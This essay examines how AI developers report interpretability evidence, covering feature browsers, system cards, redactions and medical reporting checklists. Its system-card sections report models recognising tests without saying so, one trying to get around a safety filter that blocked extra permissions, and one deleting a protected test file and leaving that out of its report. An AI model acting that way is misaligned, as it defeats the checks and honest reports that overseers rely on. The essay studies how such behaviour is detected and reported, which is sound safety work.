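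Neuronpedia doesn't offer every function for every dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small*, its page for a dictionary that OpenAI released in 2023, has a random button and a notice that searching with one's own text isn't enabled. The missing search matters less than it would for a closed model, because a reader can download the model and the dictionary and run the search elsewhere. OpenAI published complete dictionaries for GPT-2 small, including one that Neuronpedia lists with 131,072 latents, but only feature visualizations for GPT-4.

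### Disclosure or display

A browser counts as disclosure if visitors can find things that the developer wouldn't have picked to show them. The GPT-4 viewer best meets this standard, since Willison found a muddled latent just by using the random button. Haiku's 50 random latents also count, although the sample is small and probably flattering. The Sonnet pages are mainly display, because almost every route through them starts from something the developer found interesting, but they do let readers correct a label and contain far more text than the paper could print.

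None of the three is real disclosure for claims about behaviour, because visitors can't supply text or change a latent. Technical difficulty is a weak excuse, since the team had built one interface that showed which latents were active on a prompt and another for steering, according to the Sonnet paper's list of contributions. Another co-author released an open tool with the first function, which McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, calls a "prompt-centric" view.

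As a middle option, a developer could put a text box on its website that returns the activations of its published latents on any text a visitor enters. Outsiders could then measure sensitivity on a closed model without access to its weights. In an afternoon, Anthropic could add random latents from more of Haiku's layers, and OpenAI could explain in one sentence how it chose the 65,536 latents.

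## Interpretability evidence in system cards

A mistaken finding in a system card can do more damage than a wrong label on the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which would waste some of a few researchers' time, because the developer may rely on the finding when deciding whether to release a model. The developer makes money from the release, most of the people who bear the risk will never read the card, and outsiders usually see the evidence only after the decision. Anthropic published cards for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so a careful review of one card may take until the next model is released.

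No formula turns this evidence into a decision. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's judgements about whether a model has crossed a new risk threshold "a function of vibes", though usually good ones. When Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited incidents during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders can understand an incident fairly easily, but they can judge a claim about a model's activations only by the numbers published with it.

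### What the cards report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) describes what its researchers believe was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. They focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well partly because it has noticed the test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

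The table covers two findings from that card and two from the Mythos Preview card. A snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training.

| Finding | Method | Sample | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5: latents for fake or fictional content became more active on misbehaviour tests during training | An SAE on the middle layer, used to compare an early snapshot with the final model | Eight sets of prompts | Ordinary documents and chat questions |
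| Sonnet 4.5: suppressing such latents sometimes increases misbehaviour | Steering with ten latents and four vectors made by subtracting activations | 100 prompts in the main test | Ten random latents |
| Mythos Preview: the model recognises some tests without mentioning it | Descriptions of activations written by a language model | Audit conversations, with no total given alongside the result | About 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions |
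| Mythos Preview: latents for manipulation or guilt were active during some bad behaviour in training | SAE latents for a list of concepts chosen mostly in advance | No count of transcripts | A threshold set on a separate collection of transcripts |

The steering experiment has the best control. Its 100 prompts were honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of them, and it mentioned the possibility of a test more than 80% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the vectors related to evaluation awareness, misbehaviour rose to 8–9% at most, and for many vectors it stayed at zero. Suppressing the ten random latents produced no misbehaviour. If each was tested on every prompt, that is zero cases in 1,000, so the effect probably depends on which direction is suppressed.

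That control is incomplete because the random latents matched the other latents in strength but not the four subtracted vectors, whose lengths varied. The effect also depended on the test. It amounted to one or a few cases on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and disappeared on a test about financial crime. Anthropic reports these weaker results too, although many papers would omit them.

The training finding for Mythos Preview is much harder to judge. Anthropic sampled transcripts from post-training, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant, and flagged any on which a chosen latent's peak activation was in the top 1% relative to the calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying clusters. The card includes three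 episodes "out of many more".

If the list had 50 latents that fired independently, each on 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of those transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would trip at least one. Most of the selection happens in the later filters, but Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts entered and left each one, so readers can't tell from the three episodes how common such problems were.

Other cards have put shorter claims in their summaries. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", where "largely" could mean 70% of the time or 99%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried both attribution graphs and SAE latents.

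OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* emphasizes other safety measures, including an alignment evaluation that can block internal use and monitoring of everything the model does, even its written reasoning. But OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will have to rely more on evidence from activations. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of system card reporting by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without testing the models themselves.

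### Claims about what a model knew

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports in its summary that latents for concealment and manipulation showed that earlier versions of the model were "aware their actions were deceptive" in several episodes of misbehavior. In one, a safety filter stopped the model from giving a process extra permissions. The model agreed that the block was appropriate but then tried to get around it.

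Anthropic is more careful in the detailed section on that episode, where it concludes that the latents tracked the workaround but not any belief that it was wrong, and that the model seemed to regard the workaround as legitimate. The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, since people can hide something they feel entitled to do, but anyone who read only the summary would get a worse impression of the model than the evidence supports. The summary's wording better fits another episode, in which the model accidentally saw the answer to its task and planned how to avoid looking suspicious. But the model planned this in its written reasoning, so the activations add little evidence.

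Anthropic also makes the claim in the summary for Claude Mythos 5, writing that the model is aware that its reckless actions "are transgressive while it engages in them". A latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" might represent only the code, with no attitude towards it. Anthropic has some evidence from Mythos Preview that the latent represents more than that. Strongly amplifying it made the model stop and refuse, and the ten emotion vectors most similar to it were all for negative emotions. But the three closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, which is small, though probably well above chance.

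### How often Mythos Preview silently recognised a test

Anthropic measured unspoken evaluation awareness with an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe in words the activations at a single token. The researchers first removed audit conversations whose setup mentioned testing or monitoring. They then applied the verbalizer to the token just before each of the model's replies and graded the descriptions for signs that the model took the conversation for a test. They warn that the verbalizer may make up details.

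They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. Counting the ambiguous turns as awareness would raise the last figure to 17%.

The choice of unit matters even more. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of individual conversations and in a majority of full investigations, each of which can include several conversations. Anthropic suggests that conversations held after the test, which discuss evaluation more openly, may partly explain the figure for investigations. Accumulation could also explain much of it. If every turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, about 30% of conversations with four or five turns would include at least one such turn, as would 55% of investigations with ten turns. "One turn in thirteen" and "most investigations" can therefore describe the same behaviour. Anthropic deserves credit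 for publishing both figures, since a developer that wanted to sound reassuring could have published only the per-turn rate.

| What a reader needs | Given? |
|---|---|
| Number of turns, conversations and investigations | Not with the result |
| Number of conversations removed beforehand | No |
| Share of turns, including ambiguous ones | Yes |
| Share of conversations | Yes |
| Share of investigations | "A majority", with a histogram |
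| Split between spoken and unspoken awareness | On a chart; the text says "most" |
| False-alarm rate in ordinary use | Yes: 7 of about 2,700 turns |
| False-alarm rate in tense situations that are real | No |
| Detection rate of the verbalizer | No |
| Agreement between the automated grader and people | No |
| Agreement with a second method | In words only: "weakly correlated" |
| Version of the model | Several, not all of them final |
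| Effect of the awareness on behaviour | Partly, from steering an earlier version |

Two of the missing rows could change the answer a lot. If the verbalizer flags a share *d* of the turns where awareness is present and a share *f* of those where it isn't, then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{d - f}$$

The coding sessions suggest that *f* is about 0.3%. With *d* at 90%, the true share would be about 8%, close to what Anthropic reported. With *d* at 50%, it would be 15%. But coding sessions are calm, while the audits involve things like weapons and threats of shutdown, and Anthropic concedes that false alarms could be more common in high-stakes settings. If *f* were 5% there and *d* were 90%, the true share would fall to 3%. (This treats the whole 7.6% as the verbalizer's work, although the model mentioned some of it openly.)

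Anthropic already has the data for a partial detection rate. Its chart divides the 7.6% into turns where the model mentioned a test, turns where only the verbalizer detected awareness, and turns with both. Among the turns where the model mentioned a test, the share that the verbalizer also flagged is a detection rate for easy cases, which Anthropic could report in one sentence.

The second method, a probe built from prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that didn't, was noisy. All four examples in the card come from conversations that both methods flagged and where the probe's activation was in its top 5%, so they are probably clearer than a typical flagged turn.

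Suppressing evaluation awareness in an earlier version of the model moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. Steering with random vectors had smaller effects or no statistically clear effect. Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

### Why reassurance needs a detection rate

In the findings so far, researchers saw something worrying. A claim that a problem is absent also needs evidence of how often the method detects that problem when it is present.

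For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception, and no latents for deception or secrecy among those that stood out as changing over training. The researchers call their experiments "far from airtight". They compared two snapshots, so a deception latent that was equally active in both wouldn't have stood out. They also averaged over tokens, which could hide a brief decision to deceive. A latent that reaches a strength of 10 on five tokens out of 5,000 and is inactive on the rest has the same average as one that stays at 0.01 throughout. Anthropic reports that the SAE worked about equally well on different snapshots but gives neither its error nor its L0.

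The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which an interpretability method probably missed something. In one training episode, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify and didn't mention this in its report. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE latent for awareness of a grader. The researchers trust the verbalizer here and suspect that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. If they are wrong, the verbalizer's references to a grader were false. Either way, one of the two methods failed in a case that Anthropic chose to include, and people outside the company don't know how often such failures occur.

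To measure a detection rate, a developer can plant problems:

1. Train several copies of a model to have different hidden flaws, and keep some clean copies.
2. Give them to auditors who don't know which are which, with the tools and time that a real audit allows.
3. Report how many flaws the auditors found, and how many they "found" in clean copies.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. The result is encouraging for audits by insiders, but the exercise involved only one flaw, and the successful teams didn't rely on SAEs alone.

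A useful test can be small. If auditors found all of 14 planted flaws, the detection rate for flaws of that kind would be at least 81% with 95% confidence, since 0.81¹⁴ is about 0.05. The main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the result may overstate how often auditors would find accidental flaws.

The test also has to cover the whole pipeline. If a latent responds to 80% of bad transcripts, the automated filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them, the pipeline catches 51%. Three days after publishing its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Readers of the original wording could have overestimated how much the test showed.

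Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, reports "no new concerning alignment properties", but without such a rate, readers cannot judge how likely that conclusion is to be wrong.

### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't specify sample sizes, controls or detection rates, and it doesn't require anyone to examine a model's internals. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A system card that left out an unflattering denominator would probably be hard to challenge under that prohibition.

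The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign the chapter agree to evaluate their models with scientific rigour, including attention to validity and reproducibility, and to report to the European Commission's AI Office. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. This is the closest either text comes to a rule against hand-picked examples. Even if all five samples looked fine, however, up to 45% of the rest could still be bad, at 95% confidence.

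The Code also lists "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, among its examples of evaluation methods, but it doesn't require companies to use them or provide a detection rate. The random samples go to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary, from which companies may remove sensitive details.

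## Good and bad reasons for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they can call almost anything sensitive, including a poor result. Templeton and colleagues explain the omissions in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper very briefly. They write that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", and that they therefore did not report its size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer. For more, they refer readers to a general statement of Anthropic's views on safety.

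This is better than silence, but the team doesn't say which reason applies to which omission. Readers can't tell whether it withheld the model's size for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both. The team also lists its three omissions only as examples, so the list may be incomplete. The paper gives no figure for downstream loss, for instance, and readers can't tell whether the team withheld it or never measured it.

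The same section of the paper gives the exact sizes of the three dictionaries, the share of dead latents in each, and bounds on L0 and variance explained. Anthropic evidently thought it could publish these without revealing the model's size, and judging by the arithmetic, it was probably right.

### What a rival could work out

The case for trade secrecy is strongest for facts about the model itself. A rival that knows a model's size can estimate what it costs to run, and therefore how far the developer could cut its prices. The rival can also copy disclosed design choices without paying for the experiments behind them.

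Much of this follows from the hidden dimension *D*, the length of the model's activation vectors. Each layer of a standard transformer has about 4*D*² weights in its attention module and 8*D*² in its MLP, so a model with *n* layers has roughly

$$N \approx 12\,n\,D^2$$

weights. If *D* is 8,192, each layer has about 805 million. A rival that guessed there were between 60 and 100 layers would put the model at 48 to 81 billion weights. (The formula works less well for models that split each MLP into many parts and use only a few of them per token.)

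An unnormalised reconstruction error can give *D* away. Templeton and colleagues rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equals *D*. Suppose a developer does the same and reports a squared error of 2,867 alongside a normalised error of 35%. Dividing one by the other gives the variance of the activations:

$$\frac{2{,}867}{0.35} \approx 8{,}190$$

With this scaling, the variance can't exceed *D*, and it is close to *D* if the average activation vector is short. Developers tend to choose round binary numbers, so the rival would guess 8,192. The rival could not have worked this out from the normalised error alone.

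Units on a chart of training compute can have the same effect. Training a dictionary of *M* latents on *T* tokens takes roughly

$$C \approx 12\,D\,M\,T$$

operations, so anyone who knows *C*, *M* and *T* can solve for *D*. Templeton and colleagues don't list the plots that lack units, but for a chart of loss against compute this would be a good reason. Labeling the axis in multiples of the smallest training run would keep the secret too, and would show readers how much extra compute each improvement took.

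Ratios are usually safe to disclose, but not always. If a developer announced that its dictionary had 33,554,432 latents, and that this was 4,096 for every dimension of the activation vector, a rival could divide the first number by the second to find the number of dimensions, *D*.

Two harmless numbers can also be harmful together. An earlier example had a model whose loss rose from 2.0 to 2.3 when it ran on the dictionary's reconstruction, equivalent to cutting its training compute to about 6%. Suppose the developer publishes the 6% and the rise of 0.3 but keeps the original loss secret. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a rival can recover it:

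$$L = \frac{0.3}{0.06^{-0.05}-1} \approx 2.0$$

The answer depends heavily on the exponent, but a rival can estimate that from its own models. The developer should publish the 6% and leave out the rise.

A rival would learn much less from the other statistics. The share of dead features depends mostly on how the team trained the dictionary, and Gao and colleagues have already published ways to keep it low. Normalised error is a slightly better clue to a model's size, because Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But the error also depends on the layer, the sparsity, the training method and the text, so a rival would learn very little from it. If circuit tracing fails on 73 prompts out of 100, a rival can't use that figure to work out how many weights the model has. A competitor might quote it in advertising, but couldn't use it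 to build a better model.

Withheld details also become less valuable to competitors as a model ages. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and has since replaced it several times. A rival would probably gain little in December 2026 from learning its hidden dimension.

### Speeding up AI development

A finding can be dangerous to publish even if its owner has no commercial interest in it. If AI is already advancing too fast to be safe, publishing a discovery that helps everyone build stronger models could increase the danger.

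Interpretability researchers have argued on public forums for years about whether to withhold findings that could advance capabilities. Some who support the field have urged colleagues to share a finding that could significantly advance the strongest models only within a network of people committed to not using it that way. They accept that this would also slow safety research. Others prefer to decide case by case, weighing how much a finding helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities. Sceptics have asked for an example of a major AI advance that interpretability decisively influenced. The usual answer, that a tool good enough to find faults in a model would also be good for improving it, is a plausible prediction but doesn't provide the example they asked for.

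Whoever is right, the argument is about methods and discoveries, and it hardly applies to statistics on how well a method worked. The Sonnet paper includes the dictionary's loss function, its sparsity coefficient and a procedure for choosing its size and training time, all of which would help another company's interpretability team far more than a failure count would. A developer that publishes its method but withholds the error rate on these grounds has already released the more useful information.

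Reports of failed experiments are a partial exception, because they save other people from repeating the experiments. That is a benefit when the experiment was about training dictionaries, but the developer has a case for leaving out the details if the failed method was for training the model itself.

### Harmful latents, private text and future tests

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute or training, is commercially sensitive.

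The first reason would apply to latents for weapons or drugs on an open model, where anyone who knew which latents drive refusal could suppress them. On a closed model, knowing a latent's number doesn't help outsiders, because they can't access the activations. A more serious worry is that a detailed account of what triggers a refusal could help someone word a request to avoid it. The weights might also leak. Either risk could justify leaving out an attribution graph for a refusal, or the latents in it, but not how many graphs the team made.

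Withholding unpleasant text that is already public spares readers from seeing it but doesn't keep it from criminals. Templeton and colleagues didn't link to the examples for one harm-related latent, but the passages in their feature browser come from public collections.

Privacy and copyright are good reasons for withholding passages from a model's training data. A passage might include somebody's address or a page of a novel, and publishing it would also confirm that the developer trained on it. But a percentage or an average calculated from thousands of passages doesn't reveal any of them. The main exception is how often each latent is active. If a latent for Swahili were active on 2% of a developer's training data but only 0.1% of ordinary web text, a rival could infer that the developer had collected a lot of Swahili. Measuring the frequencies on public text avoids this problem.

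The last reason for withholding details is specific to AI. Future models will probably learn from text that includes today's research papers. If researchers publish the scenarios from a honeypot test, a later model may recognise them, and its good behaviour on the test will be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A developer can filter its own papers out of its training data, but it will struggle to catch every forum post that quotes them, and it can't control what other companies filter. This is a strong argument for keeping test prompts private but a weak one for hiding the results, because a result such as "misbehaviour rose to 8% on 100 prompts" doesn't reveal the prompts.

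The table sets the five grounds against the information that readers need.

| Information | Trade secrets | Faster AI development | Misuse | Privacy and copyright | Future tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers found the latents, and how many they inspected | No | No | No | No | No |
| Variance explained and L0 | Barely | No | No | No | No |
| Downstream loss | Yes as a raw loss, barely as a share of compute | No | No | No | No |
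| Dead share | Barely | No | No | No | No |
| Scores for random latents and a null baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| Failure rate of circuit tracing | No | No | Only if split by type of disguise | No | No |
| Failed experiments | If they concern how the model was trained | Same | Rarely | No | No |
| Example passages | If from training data | No | Rarely | If from private or copyrighted text | No |
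| Detection rate of a safety test | No | No | Only if split by type of flaw | No | Barely |
| Prompts used in a safety test | No | No | Sometimes | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable, but developers have reason to withhold very few of the statistics. The strongest reasons for withholding details apply to text and the model's design. Some of the statistics, especially the null baseline, cost money to measure, and a developer that didn't want to pay for a measurement should say so instead of calling the number confidential.

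### Substitutes that keep the secret

Even when a developer has a good reason to withhold something, it can usually publish a version that answers most of the reader's question.

| Secret | Substitute | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error in raw units | Normalised error | Almost nothing |
| Training compute | Multiples of the smallest run | The absolute cost |
| The model's loss | Equivalent share of training compute | A way to check the calculation |
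| An exact figure | A range with both ends | Some precision |
| Passages from training data | Public passages that activate the same latent | Concepts that are rare in public text |
| Test prompts | A few samples now and the rest later | The chance to check the test straight away |
| The model's size | Release on a stated date | Time |

Public text is a proven substitute, since all three feature browsers for closed models use it. But it works badly for latents that respond to private conversations. For those latents, a developer could have a language model write passages similar to the ones that activated the latent, as Tian and colleagues did, and publish those that activate it about as strongly as the originals. The developer would have to label the passages as synthetic and report how many attempts failed, because a language model may write tidier examples than people do.

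If a developer delays releasing its test prompts, readers need some protection against the prompts being edited in the meantime. The developer can publish a hash of the prompt list along with the paper. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. When the developer retires the test and releases the prompts, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the list is the original. The hash wouldn't show whether the developer had run other tests and left them out of the paper, so the developer still needs to report how many it ran.

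A reported range should have both a lower and an upper bound. "Between 65% and 75%" of variance explained would protect the exact figure and be much more useful than the Sonnet paper's "at least 65%".

### When a developer withholds the main evidence

A recent dispute outside interpretability shows what a developer can and can't achieve by openly marking its omissions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, extensive access to internal data and could redact anything non-public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

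Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

Readers of the assessment know that something was removed, roughly what it concerns, who removed it and why, which is far more than they would learn from most interpretability papers. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, whereas with a single clear measurement they would only have to trust METR to copy it correctly.

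A year earlier, Anthropic had withheld much less. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both the full and redacted versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work. METR considered how much was redacted and why, whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they mattered to any disagreement with the report. The redactions were fairly small, Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR judged them reasonable on balance. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted material about differences between models that had been important to METR's assessment, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

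Marking redactions shows readers that evidence was withheld only if the developer's draft included that evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet it relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR didn't review whether leaving that material out was appropriate. A document with no redactions can therefore withhold more than a heavily redacted one, and interpretability papers almost never have marked redactions.

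Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a true but vague figure can mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording is true of that figure, but would be equally true of 1.2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. A range such as "1.7 to 2.2" would have kept the exact estimate private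 and alerted readers to that possibility.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, then asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's redacted assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive" and repeating that it could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

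Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title. Byrne accepts that there is a case for not publishing the material, but argues that the committee could still see it in confidence, and asks for a copy by 11 December. This distinction is useful because a parliamentary committee doesn't compete with the developer, so showing it a secret doesn't give the secret to rivals as publishing would. A copy could still leak, but a developer that refuses confidential access needs to argue that a leak is likely, because the competitive harm from publication is no longer enough to justify the refusal.

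Confidential access has its own drawback. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because the science of these risks is too young to have settled methods for an auditor to apply. Interpretability researchers also still disagree about what counts as an interpretable latent or a satisfying circuit, so an evaluator's private verdict that a dictionary is "good" wouldn't help much. An evaluator could be very useful for simpler jobs, such as drawing the random sample of latents itself or confirming that a published failure count includes every prompt.

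A short list is enough to cover the remaining omissions. In a forum comment on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato listed three things that METR had redacted: details of a checklist that OpenAI filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of them affected the conclusions. An interpretability team could do the same in a paragraph. For downstream loss, it might write: "We measured this on public text and are withholding the raw loss because it would help rivals estimate our training compute. The equivalent share of compute is between 5% and 10%." If the team never measured downstream loss, it would only need to say so.

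## Reporting checklists in other sciences and whether they work

Biologists, medical researchers and psychologists dealt with selective reporting long before interpretability researchers did. They tried several remedies, and medical researchers in particular have measured how well theirs work. Checklists help very little unless somebody compares them with the paper.

### Three precedents

Microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, came into wide use in the late 1990s. A typical paper named the few dozen genes that seemed to matter, and readers often couldn't see the other measurements or tell how the team had processed them. Someone reading about the Golden Gate Bridge latent is in much the same position. In 2001, Alvis Brazma and colleagues proposed MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), a list of what authors should supply so that others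 can interpret and repeat the analysis. Journals soon began requiring authors to put their data in a public database. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent for interpretability guidelines.

Most clinical trials measure many outcomes, and a team that picks its main outcome after seeing the results can make a useless drug look effective. If a drug does nothing and the trial measures 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches statistical significance at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

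Medicine has two defences against selective reporting. The first is registration, in which a team enters its planned outcomes in a public, time-stamped registry before enrolling patients. An international committee of medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication in 2005. The second is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist introduced in 1996 for the finished paper. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has 30 items and a diagram of how many participants reached each stage of the trial.

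Psychologists worried that some results were never published because journals preferred studies that confirmed their hypotheses. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

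Several items carry over to interpretability with little change:

| Source | What authors must report | Nearest equivalent in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| MIAME | The raw data from each array | The score of each latent in the sample, as well as the average |
| MIAME | How they normalised and processed the data | How they rescaled activations, and which tokens they left out |
| CONSORT | How many participants entered, received the treatment and were analysed, with reasons for losses | How many prompts they tried, traced and explained, with reasons for dropping the rest |
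| CONSORT | Important changes after the start, including unplanned outcomes | Steering strengths or measures they changed after seeing results |
| CONSORT | All harms in each group | What else got worse when they steered the model |
| Registered reports | Quality checks that must succeed for the result to mean anything | Whether the method finds a feature that they planted |
| Registered reports | Exploratory analyses, in a separate section | Latents they found by browsing, listed apart from the planned sample |

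### What the precedents achieved

In the best-known test of microarray papers, John Ioannidis and colleagues (2009) had analysts try to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers. *Nature Genetics* had published the papers in 2005 and 2006, when it already required public data. The analysts reproduced two, reproduced six partly or with discrepancies, and couldn't reproduce the other ten, mostly because the data weren't available. The study didn't compare these papers with ones from before MIAME, so the standard may still have helped, but requiring researchers to deposit data didn't guarantee that usable data would be available.

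*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises the main evidence on CONSORT, a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant at the review's strict 1% level. One of the five was large, with papers in endorsing journals 1.8 times as likely to explain adequately how the trial hid upcoming treatment assignments from the staff enrolling patients.

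None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may have better editors. Hopewell and colleagues accept that the evidence can't prove CONSORT caused the improvement. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT even if it only recommended the checklist to authors. Three of the five people who wrote the summary disclose that they belonged to CONSORT's executive.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, found that journals can endorse a reporting guideline and still publish trials that violate it. They compared the planned and reported outcomes of all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which lets a team change its outcomes if it declares the change, but 58 of the trials had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes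 and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without declaring them.

The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals published none. One of these, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, replied that it uses its own judgement to decide which outcomes to report.

Those journals were not unusual. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled data on 6,314 studies and found that between 29% and 37% had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. Some of these discrepancies may be harmless, since most of the underlying articles didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change. Some trials are also registered too late or too vaguely for readers to check whether the outcome changed. *Comparison of Clinical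 Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* excluded 170 of 559 published trials for such reasons: 4 had no registration, 92 were registered only after they finished, and 74 were registered without a clear primary outcome.

Still, registration let outsiders discover all this. Nobody could audit the Claude 3 Sonnet paper in the same way, because there is no dated plan to compare it with.

The most striking numbers come from registered reports. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 of them with 152 ordinary psychology papers and checked whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap could come from the choice of topic, since more than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer this format for hypotheses they doubt. But the share was still 50% among the registered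 reports that weren't replications. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96% of the time, so selective reporting probably explains much of the difference.

### Why asking is not enough

Several teams have run randomised experiments on journals' own procedures. The largest, described in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), involved 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For a randomly chosen half, the journal asked authors to fill in ARRIVE, the reporting checklist for animal research. No paper in either group complied fully with it.

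That was a strict test, because full compliance meant satisfying all 38 parts of the checklist. The results for the separate parts are more informative, but only one part improved. The share of papers with adequate details of how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. No one compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts at any stage.

In a small study, *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?*, Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) examined 12 randomly chosen trials from journals that publish authors' checklists. Six teams had used the wrong version of the checklist. Of the other six, only one had submitted a checklist that matched its paper on all six items examined.

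Asking reviewers to do the checking doesn't seem to help much either. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023), journals emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important and most neglected CONSORT items. The published papers adequately covered 69.3% of them, compared with 66.6% when reviewers got no email, a difference that could easily be chance. In a parallel experiment on trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% with the email and 45.6% without. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to help earlier, by giving authors writing templates with the checklist items built in, and concluded that *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates* improves completeness.

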